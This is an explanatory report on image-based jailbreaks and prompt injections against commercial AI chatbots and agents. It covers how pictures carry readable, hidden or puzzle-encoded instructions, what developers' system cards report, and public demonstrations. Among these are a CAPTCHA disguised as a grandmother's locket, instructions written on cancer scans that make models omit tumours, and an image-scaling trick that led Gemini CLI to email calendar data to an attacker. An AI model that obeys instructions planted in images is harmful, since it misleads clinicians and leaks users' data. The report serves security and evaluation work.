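# Attacks through images on commercial AI chatbots: what public red-team reports show

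## What is an attack through an image?

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots that accept images as well as typed text. People ask them questions about charts, photos of menus and screenshots of error messages. Each chatbot is built around a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text together and answers in text. In this report, "the assistant" means the whole product, including the model and the hidden instructions, filters, image processing and tools that the company adds around it.

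An attack through an image uses a picture to make an assistant misbehave. The picture may carry a request that the assistant should refuse, or an instruction that the user never gave and perhaps never saw. When OpenAI opened image input to the general public in September 2023, it published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and this one already included a test with screenshots of forbidden requests.

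### How a picture gets into the model

The service first shrinks the picture if it is too large. OpenAI's current guide for developers describes measuring an image by covering it with a grid of patches, each 32 pixels square. The number of patches is the width divided by 32 times the height divided by 32, with each quotient rounded up, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch counts as roughly one token, the unit used to measure a model's input; in typed text, a token is a word or part of one. If the count exceeds the limit for the model and the chosen level of detail, the service shrinks the picture. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6, which is shrunk from 35,344 patches to 2,500, or about 1,600 pixels on each side.

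Anthropic's *Vision* guide describes much the same procedure for Claude, with patches of 28 pixels. A 3840 × 2160 picture shrinks to 1456 × 819 pixels on models before Claude 4.7, and to 2576 × 1449 on later ones. Anthropic warns that shrinking can make text less legible, so a newer model may read small print that an older one cannot. Comparisons between tests of old and new models need to account for this difference.

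The model then turns the pixels into numbers. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a post from the chip maker's own red team, describes this step for Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta. An encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, in the same space as the vectors for typed words. The vector for a patch that shows the word STOP on a road sign ends up close to the vector for the typed word "STOP". The software then puts the image and text vectors into a single sequence, which one network processes. NVIDIA describes OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in the same way, though it did not design those models, and OpenAI has since scheduled both for shutdown.

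A language model has no reliable way to separate material to describe from instructions to obey. The software labels which parts of the sequence come from the user or a web page and where an image begins, but these labels are only more input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an old flaw in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that flaw by passing form input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and David C thinks there may never be a comparable fix.

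*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some support for this from experiments on text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation with the wrong labels attached. Passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning, even when they were labeled as the user's words. The same weakness probably applies to words in images, but the researchers did not test this.

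OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user. Instructions in images come last, under the heading "No Authority". A model should ignore them unless a higher-ranked source has told it to follow them.

That exception is a significant one. A user who photographs the assembly sheet of a bookshelf and types "take me through these steps" has given the picture some authority. The model therefore has to judge from context, each time, whether to act on the words in an image. OpenAI can train a model to follow the rule but cannot guarantee that the model will follow it. David C describes all such training as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

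### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an assistant to produce something its rules forbid. The user is the attacker. For example, Anthropic does not allow Claude to name people in pictures. A mild jailbreak would be a film fan preparing a still so that Claude names the actor in it. Nobody has deceived the fan, who chose the picture, knows what is in it and wants the answer.

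A prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user has placed in material the assistant processes, and that the assistant follows. The user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria. An advertiser has planted an instruction in one listing, and the assistant recommends that apartment whether or not it meets the criteria. If the instruction were in a photo of the living room instead of the listing's text, this would be an attack through an image.

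People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote a post complaining about it. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, while a jailbreak tries to get round the safety measures inside the model itself. Sorting cases by who attacks whom mostly gives the same result, but not always. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that must give hints but no solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. This is an injection by the letter of Willison's definition, since the developer's text is the trusted part, but a jailbreak when sorted by who attacks whom, since the pupil is a user who wants something the rules forbid.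 The second way of sorting is more useful for reading test results because it defines success. A jailbreak succeeds when the forbidden answer appears, and an injection succeeds when the assistant does something for a third party.

What an attacker can make the assistant do depends on the product. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* divides an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A photo in a listing is a source. If the assistant can only chat, the worst outcome is a bad recommendation. If it can also read the user's email and send messages, the attacker can use those capabilities as sinks. A jailbreaker doesn't need the assistant to have such capabilities, because the answer itself is the goal.

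### Four kinds of image

The simplest attack image is a picture of readable text. The attacker sends a photo or screenshot of a request instead of typing it. *FigStep* (2023) is an early academic study of this method, and OpenAI tested GPT-4V the same year by converting a collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. The attacker doesn't need to program or know anything about the model, but the letters must be large enough to stay readable when the image is shrunk.

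Some images contain text that the model reads but people overlook because it is too faint, too small or placed where nobody looks. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it; a scan of that CV would be an image of this kind. Hidden text is useful for injection but not for jailbreaking, since a jailbreaker has nobody to hide the text from. Injection is also harder, because the attacker must get a stranger's assistant to process the image and must make the text subtle enough that a person won't notice it but clear enough to survive resizing. The text must also be in the visible image, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models do not receive an image's metadata, such as the camera and date information stored in the file.

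A picture can also stand for a word without containing any letters. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a model was given a row of three drawings: a printer, a person waving and a globe. It interpreted them as an instruction to print "hello world", the traditional first exercise in programming, and wrote the program. OpenAI uses the term "image synonyms" for pictures that replace words in a sentence. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) extends the idea to four types of attack in which the input looks harmless on the surface but the arrangement of the picture conveys the meaning. The accompanying text in those tests contains none of the words that would normally trigger a refusal, so a model that understands the request must have got it from the image.

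Such puzzles take some ingenuity to design but require no special access. They work only on models that can solve picture puzzles, and NVIDIA argues that developers made the attack practical by working to improve models' visual reasoning. Better safeguards may make blurred or tiny text less of a worry, but developers want to keep the puzzle-solving ability that this attack relies on.

Another kind of attack makes small computed changes to an image's pixels. A program adjusts the pixels step by step, checking each time how the vectors the model computes from the image change, until the model interprets the picture in a way that a person looking at it would not guess. *FigStep* includes a variant that starts from random noise and alters it until its vectors come close to those of an image containing a written request. To do this directly, the attacker needs a copy of the model's image encoder,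 which produces the vectors, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release theirs. An outsider can only compute the changes on an open model, and they may not work on the commercial one or may be spoiled when the service resizes the image. This attack requires the most skill and computing of the four kinds, and success on an open model is weak evidence about a commercial product.

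### Why a text filter misses them, and what surrounds the model

A filter that scans only typed text can detect very little in any of these cases, because the typed message may be a polite question about a picture that contains everything objectionable. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that text-matching rules cannot search images. The obvious fix is to run optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictured letters into text, and scan the result. This helps with readable text, but it helps with overlooked text only if the OCR program detects everything the model does. It is useless against the printer, the waving person, the globe and computed pixel changes, because they contain no letters to recognise.

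Even where OCR works, someone still has to decide which text is suspicious. Ordinary photographs often contain commands, such as those on road signs and fire doors, and David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. NVIDIA concludes that defenders should put more of their effort into checking what an assistant is about to write or do. An output check applies no matter how the request got in. In practice, developers layer several measures. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a survey by an international panel of researchers, described this approach in its second update and noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time.

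Many of these layers belong to the assistant, not the model. Researchers often prefer to test through the developer interface, or API, which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software, because it is faster than clicking through an app and gives more control. The caller writes the developer's instructions and, with OpenAI's models, chooses the level of detail at which the service processes an image. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI makes these choices. OpenAI writes that users may not know that system or developer messages exist. When a conversation grows too long for the model, ChatGPT drops part of it, possibly without the user's knowledge. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images in one API request, but only 20 per turn in its app at claude.ai.

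OpenAI has also added automated monitors to its products that look for injections, sandboxes that confine any code the model runs, and a step where the assistant asks the user to confirm a purchase. An attack that works through the API may therefore fail in the app. The reverse can also happen, because the app may have a browser or email connection that the API test lacked and that an injection could exploit. The API doesn't give access to the bare model either. OpenAI's system blocks CAPTCHAs, the picture tests websites use to tell people from programs, so a tester whose image is blocked doesn't learn how the model would have responded.

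### Terms for the tests

Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or attack goals that the judge counts as successful, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. For example, if one of ten attempts at a single goal succeeds, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals.

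A snapshot is a model version that has a fixed name and that the developer says it will not change, such as the version of GPT-4.1 mini that OpenAI lists under the date 2025-04-14. An alias, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4.1-mini", is a name that the developer can point at a newer version. A tester who recorded only the alias may be unable to tell later which version gave the answers.

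## What do developers report about their own models?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the model behind ChatGPT's first public image input, in 2022 and began letting outside users try it in March 2023. It published the system card that September. OpenAI has replaced the model many times since, so the card's scores are out of date, but newer cards still use the same basic method. The developer collects requests that a model should refuse, puts all or part of each request into an image, and counts how often the model refuses.

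### GPT-4V: two tests and a perfect score

In its screenshot test, OpenAI checked whether text jailbreaks would also work as images. It used jailbreaks that people had been writing since ChatGPT's launch, typically elaborate arguments that got a model to break its rules.

In the other test, OpenAI replaced up to two words in each request with images, so that a photo of a knife might stand for the verb "kill". The requests came from its text tests for GPT-4, which covered subjects such as self-harm and violent material.

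OpenAI also trained the model on forbidden requests in which images replaced some of the words. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful short phrases in each request, an image from the web replaced each phrase, and human reviewers discarded poor examples. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. It also refused every request for an "ungrounded inference", OpenAI's term for a conclusion that the picture doesn't support, such as a guess at a stranger's personality from a photo. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests behind either figure or say whether it had kept the test requests out of the training data. The 97.2% may partly reflect training on the same type of request.

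OpenAI then added an OCR filter, which scores any text it finds in an uploaded image for harmful content. With this refusal system on, GPT-4V refused every request in a set of screenshots, which met OpenAI's "internal target of a 100% refusal rate". The screenshots came from what OpenAI calls a text refusal dataset, which sounds more like a list of plainly worded forbidden requests than the jailbreak collection. OCR filters work best on plain requests in clear type.

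If a system passes all of n independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb (with 95% confidence). That is about 3% after a hundred screenshots without a failure, and 0.3% after a thousand. OpenAI didn't publish n for GPT-4V, so nobody outside the company can calculate this limit.

The rule also covers only attacks that could have come from the same set as the test cases. When the model refuses, real attackers change the picture and try again, and they keep whatever works. A collection of known jailbreaks contains only what people had already tried on text, so a high refusal rate shows that OpenAI had dealt with those but doesn't show how many others are left to find.

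OpenAI's outside red team found other problems. The card names 25 experts, who tested the model in six areas: science, medical advice, stereotyping, disinformation, hateful content and "visual vulnerabilities". They did not count success rates. Much of what they reported was error and bias, but some of it was closer to a jailbreak. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but could fail to refuse when the name or symbol was less well known. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when the user supplied a picture without the name. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that others remained. The card's printed example of a visual vulnerability is much milder. When testers showed the model state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

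### OpenAI's current image test

OpenAI introduced its current image test with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for its user. Each case combines text and an image into a forbidden request, and the score is the share of answers that the grader does not class as unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports results for seven models. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 99.9% on hate, 97.5% on extremism, 98.9% on self-harm and 98.6% on erotic content. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the chapter that it runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards, so these appear to be scores for the model alone.

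In 2023 OpenAI counted refusals, but now any harmless answer counts as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, and it stops a developer from scoring well with a model that refuses everything. But a model also scores as safe if it misreads a blurry screenshot and answers about something else. Some of the score may therefore reflect poor reading, and a later model that reads images better could lose that part of the score.

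OpenAI again doesn't report the number of cases, but the scores imply a minimum. On extremism, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.987 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.986. If every answer either passes or fails and all models got the same questions, those two models differ by at least one answer. One answer can change a score that little only in a set of more than 500, though some of those may be repeats of the same request.

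The share of unsafe answers on extremism rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 1.4% for GPT-5.5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the minor regressions as not statistically significant, but whether that is right depends on the size of the test. With about 500 independent answers per model, the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would not be significant, but the full rise since GPT-5.4 Thinking would be hard to attribute to chance. If the answers came from repeating a few dozen requests, the full rise could also be due to chance. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of requests and repeats.

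OpenAI also seems to have dropped two categories from the test. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations* lists illicit content and attack planning in addition to the four above, though it is a third-party copy of older results and therefore a weak source. GPT-4o had its two lowest scores in these categories, 94.6% and 95.6%. GPT-5 Thinking scored 98.8% and 100%, so OpenAI may have dropped them because they were too easy. Answers in these two categories would also be the most obviously useful to a jailbreaker.

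OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the image test, with a decline on hate that was not statistically significant. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their predecessors overall and significantly better on erotic content. When OpenAI updated those two models in October, it kept a separate vision section in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

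When scores are this close to 100%, the test can measure little further improvement. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests in the Astra card for that reason. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both scored 1.000 on one of them, which planted instructions in material from connected apps.

Another result in the Astra card shows that such scores are a poor guide to how a model handles a determined attacker. OpenAI had attacker programs write prompts to beat its earlier models, then tested the prompts on both old and new models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had answered at least 97.5% of forbidden image requests safely in every category, refused only 5.8% of these prompts on high-risk biology and 59.0% of those on cybersecurity. Astra refused 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively. OpenAI cautions that low scores for the older models are expected because the attacker programs targeted such models. That is fair,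 but an attacker outside OpenAI would do the same. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that had supplied none of the training data, so Astra's scores are more informative about new attacks than GPT-4V's were. OpenAI gives no separate figure for images in this test.

Jailbreak resistance does not rise with every release. Before launching GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to a company passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

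### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer typically works from screenshots. It receives one, chooses where to click or type, and then receives the next. Any web page, advert or email on the screen can therefore carry an injection into the model as part of an image.

Developers differ widely in what they publish about attacks on their own models. The news site VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and showed how attackers' success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score on one set of known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta, which releases its Llama models for others to run, relied on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. The comparison did not include xAI, the developer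 of Grok.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 system card, show that attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. As VentureBeat reports them, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time within 20 attempts and practically always within 200. The actual rate leveled off well below that, which suggests that the attacker achieved some goals quickly but failed at about a fifth of them on every attempt.

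In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A coding agent mostly reads text rather than screenshots, but the two settings also differ in their tasks and in what an attacker can reach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

Anthropic's browser tests use an adaptive attacker, a program that adjusts its attacks to the model's responses. In late 2025, Anthropic gave this attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with the improved ones. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. Most of the gain for users of that model came from the safeguards around it, which Anthropic can change without releasing a new Claude.

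For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate across similar scenarios could still be about 2%. Browser agents can often read a page's text directly as well as view the page as an image, and none of these totals lists image injections separately.

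Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. In agent tests without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those requests came from the user, so the lower refusal rate doesn't mean the model is more vulnerable to injection.

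Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions, supplies a test to several developers. OpenAI ran 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use, against Astra with safeguards enabled. An attacker with 15 tries at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of getting through at least once, while against GPT-5.6 Sol the chance was 27.0%. OpenAI gives no separate figure for attacks that an agent read from a screenshot. The Decoder reports 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

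Fifteen attempts is a small number. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The newer models are clearly harder to attack, but a figure for 15 attempts doesn't show how they would do against someone who makes many more.

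The available injection figures for Google's newest models come from Gray Swan itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, gives a 2.3% chance of compromise over 15 attacks for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the best results in Gray Swan's public tracker. These figures are not specific to images either. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions, so a developer has less influence over them than over a system card.

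In OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, human testers found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by a program, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Another program refined its emails using the agent's responses and failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers also found the agents resistant to hidden instructions and to attacks in attachments, but they exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response. It writes that the remaining attacks take considerable preparation and are often hard to reproduce.

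The table compares the main results. "Not published" means OpenAI's card omits the detail, and a dash means the detail is missing from Anthropic's summary or the press account.

| Model and date | Test | Number of cases | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Forbidden requests in screenshots | Not published | Not published | On | Refused 100% |
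| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Requests for illicit advice, after training on picture-words | Not published | Not published | Apparently model only | Refused 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Injection against a browser agent; no image figure | About 2,200 to 3,200 attacks | 100 per environment | Off; on | 8.0% of attacks succeeded; 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Injection against an agent using a graphical interface | — | 1 | Off | 17.8% succeeded |
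| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | — | 200 | Off; on | 78.6% succeeded; 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Forbidden requests combining text and image | Not published | Not published | Apparently off | 97.5% to 99.9% safe, by category |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Injection against browser agents; no image figure | 129 scenarios | — | — | 0% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Forbidden requests combining text and image | Not published | Not published | Apparently off | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
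| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan injection test; no image figure | 1,810 attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% chance of a success |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Injection tests; no image figure | — | — | — | Similar to Opus 5 or better |

Newer models have already superseded all of these. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, and the two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November.

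### What developers can test, and what they choose to publish

A developer can run tests that outsiders cannot. OpenAI, for example, could compare an early version of GPT-4V with the launch version. Its red team can read a model's internal reasoning and the rules that its filters apply, so the team can learn why an attack failed and improve the attack. OpenAI also has the computing power for large searches, and used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for jailbreaks that would work on many different requests to GPT-5.6. The four private companies that tested Astra's safeguards had some of this access, through an interface that showed which layer had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

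Developers can also test a model with and without the layers a product adds, such as hidden instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the hidden instructions include safety guidance, than through the API without such instructions. An outsider using only the app would attribute the effect of those instructions to the model itself.

Access to real user traffic is perhaps the greatest advantage developers have, but OpenAI has published little work that uses it to study images. In the summer of 2023, it sampled what early testers did with GPT-4V and used the findings to refine its tests and safeguards. It used a more powerful method for GPT-5.6, taking real ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write a new final reply, and counting how often that reply broke the rules. This produced estimates for ordinary use, such as 8.6 harassment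 policy violations per 100,000 turns. But OpenAI included only text conversations, so the estimates don't cover images.

The company that runs these tests also wants to sell the model. It selects the attacks and the categories, decides when to retire a test, and usually publishes the results on launch day. Developers do publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8%, but in the card for the model's replacement, where a bad score for the old model makes the new one look better. Anthropic's admission that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often is stronger evidence of candour, because it concerns the model it was launching.

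Developers have a decent reason to keep their test sets secret. Published attacks would help attackers, and they could end up in the training data of later models, making those models' scores less meaningful. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking it for mistakes, and mistakes do happen. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the test with a wrong configuration. HealthBench is public, so an outside researcher could in principle have caught the error, but nobody outside OpenAI could detect the same error in the image test.

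## Which attacks through images have been shown on commercial products?

The first public cases came in October 2023, within weeks of GPT-4V's launch. Denis Shiryaev, a technology entrepreneur, showed a CAPTCHA to Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, which declined to read it. He then pasted the same CAPTCHA into a photo of a locket and said the locket had come from his late grandmother. Bing Chat read out the letters. This was a jailbreak, since the user himself wanted the forbidden answer.

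Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, demonstrated an injection on ChatGPT the same month. His picture looked like an empty white square but contained text in almost the same shade, and ChatGPT responded by mentioning a sale at a cosmetics chain. Both men posted their results on social media. Such posts show that an attack worked once, but not how often it would work again. Microsoft and OpenAI have since replaced the models involved.

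Neither demonstration did much damage. Later ones are more worrying, either because someone might rely on the assistant's answer or because the assistant could also take actions.

### Instructions written on cancer scans

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested how often commercial models would leave out a tumour when an image carried a short written instruction to report the organ as healthy. They asked the models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Some of the images carried the instruction.

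The attacker in this scenario is someone other than the doctor or patient. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiology practices, on a disc or through a server, and someone with access to a scan in transit could add a line of text to it. The researchers also mention a malicious browser extension that alters what a doctor sends to the model. An attacker with such access could do harm without any AI, for instance by swapping two patients' scans, but adding text is easy and the same line works on any scan.

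The team used images from three patients for each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas (a skin cancer), endoscope images of cancers in the digestive tract, and microscope images of stained tissue. They sent each image without an attack, and then with the instruction in the typed message, the image itself, or another image sent just before it. Text in the images was clear, faint or tiny. The team ran every version three times, and a licensed physician judged the answers.

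An answer counted as harmful only if the model failed to report the lesion. If the model refused to give false information, or wrote that it was ignoring the disease because of an instruction, the physician scored the answer as harmless. The physician could see which answers came from attacks, but judging whether an answer mentions a lesion leaves fairly little room for bias.

The team tested Claude 3 Opus (the snapshot of 29 February 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024), GPT-4o (13 May 2024) and Reka Core (1 May 2024), which comes from a smaller developer. The tests ran between June and September 2024, partly through web interfaces and partly through APIs. The team also tried Gemini 1.5 but had to leave it out because Google's safeguards stopped it from working on radiology images. Anthropic and OpenAI have each replaced their models several times since.

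Clusmann and colleagues count 594 attacks, but the sample sizes in their results by model add up to 509. The table shows those results, with all three placements of the instruction combined. The last column is calculated from the two miss rates.

| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed under attack | Published attack success rate (rise in percentage points) | Share of otherwise reported lesions lost |
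|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 | 86% |

In this study, the attack success rate is the increase in the share of lesions missed when the instruction is present, rather than a share of attempts or goals. (For Claude 3 Opus the published increase is 33 points, although the two miss rates differ by 35.) Subtracting the ordinary misses makes sense, because a tumour that the model overlooks unaided is not evidence that the attack worked. But the subtraction also makes weak models look more resistant to the attack. Reka Core missed 41% of lesions without any attack, so its rate could never have exceeded 59 points.

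The last column corrects for this by dividing the rise by the share of lesions the model reported when there was no attack. This assumes that an attack never makes a model report a lesion it would otherwise have missed. By this measure, GPT-4o and Reka Core each missed about six in seven of the lesions they would otherwise have reported, and the two Claude models each missed about half.

On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint and tiny text that a doctor would overlook did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions with clear text and 14% with faint text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 Opus probably couldn't read the faint text, since it missed 35% of lesions with no attack.

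The comparison is less exact than it looks, though, because the clear, faint and tiny text seem to have gone onto different patients' images, and some lesions are easier to spot than others. The design has 162 attacks per model. Eighteen patients, three placements and three repeats already account for all of them, so every patient's image could not also have been tested at every level of visibility.

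The attack worked on every kind of image. Averaged over the models, it raised the share of lesions missed by between 32 percentage points, for ultrasound and endoscopy, and 61, for tissue slides. With only three patients per kind of image, most of the differences between kinds could be due to chance. Putting the instruction in an earlier picture was less effective than putting it in the scan or the message. The researchers suggest that a model's safeguards are more likely to catch the hidden instruction once the model has written it out in its first answer.

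They also tried two defences. One was a sentence reminding the model to behave ethically. The other was a second copy of the model, which checked the image for malicious content and then either repeated the first answer or gave its own. Neither defence, nor the two combined, helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. It isn't very surprising that the second copy failed, since it was given the same picture and could follow the same instruction. The ethical reminder did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 cases. The researchers attribute this to better alignment training at Anthropic, which is plausible, but they tested only one reminder and couldn't examine the training.

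The team asked general-purpose models, not a hospital product, to describe single images. Without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of highly suspicious cancers, so they aren't fit to diagnose anyone. The danger would come later, if models became accurate enough for doctors to trust but still followed instructions written in a scan.

### The same problem in surgical video

A follow-up with newer models suggests that this could happen. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, including two of the oncology researchers, tested four models on 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy. The models answered questions such as whether the clip showed bleeding, a polyp or a gauze sponge that a surgeon might leave behind.

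Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead. It was right 80% of the time without an attack and 50% with misleading text on screen throughout the clip. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 22%. Text that appeared only briefly, near the start or end, reduced accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 71% or 73%, depending on the timing, and o4-mini-high to 44% or 39%.

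The team looked at bleeding more closely, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. False text could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. When on-screen text falsely reported bleeding, o4-mini-high's accuracy on the clips without bleeding dropped from 97% to 50%. False text disguised as information from the surgical equipment was as effective as an obvious overlay at making o4-mini-high miss real bleeding. The disguised text had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got 93% right.

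In these bleeding tests, the text was a false statement about the video, such as a claim that there was no bleeding. This is only loosely a prompt injection, because the text doesn't give the model a command. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in images, but a surgical display may carry genuine text that the model needs to read. To resist a false caption, the model would have to detect that it contradicts the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally flagged text on the video as inconsistent.

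Zhang and colleagues also had the models describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these descriptions worse too, and the researchers conclude that it disrupts what a model perceives, not only its final answer. But a model could also adopt the caption's answer early and write a description to match, and its written reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference. Step-by-step reasoning wasn't a reliable defence. With false text on screen, it raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

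Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted all the surgical videos, although Gemini 1.5 had rejected radiology images in the oncology study. Refusing medical images can prevent this kind of harm, but only by making the model useless for interpreting them, and the protection ends once the developer lifts the restriction.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that an image can contain text that becomes visible only when a product shrinks the image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes attacks that worked on several Google products: the Gemini web app and API, Vertex AI Studio (a workbench for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Gemini CLI (a command-line tool). The attack also worked on Genspark, another company's AI product. Trail of Bits doesn't give the model versions.

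Software shrinks a picture by combining several neighbouring pixels into one, often giving some more weight than others. An attacker can adjust the pixels with the most weight so that the full-size picture looks ordinary but the smaller version contains legible words. A similar effect makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television, because the camera takes too few samples to reproduce the stripes and records a pattern that isn't on the shirt.

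In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI. The product shrank the picture, which made a hidden instruction appear, and the model followed it. The model used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. The user saw no preview of the smaller picture. Gemini CLI also didn't ask for confirmation, because the researchers had used Zapier's default settings, which approved every such action automatically.

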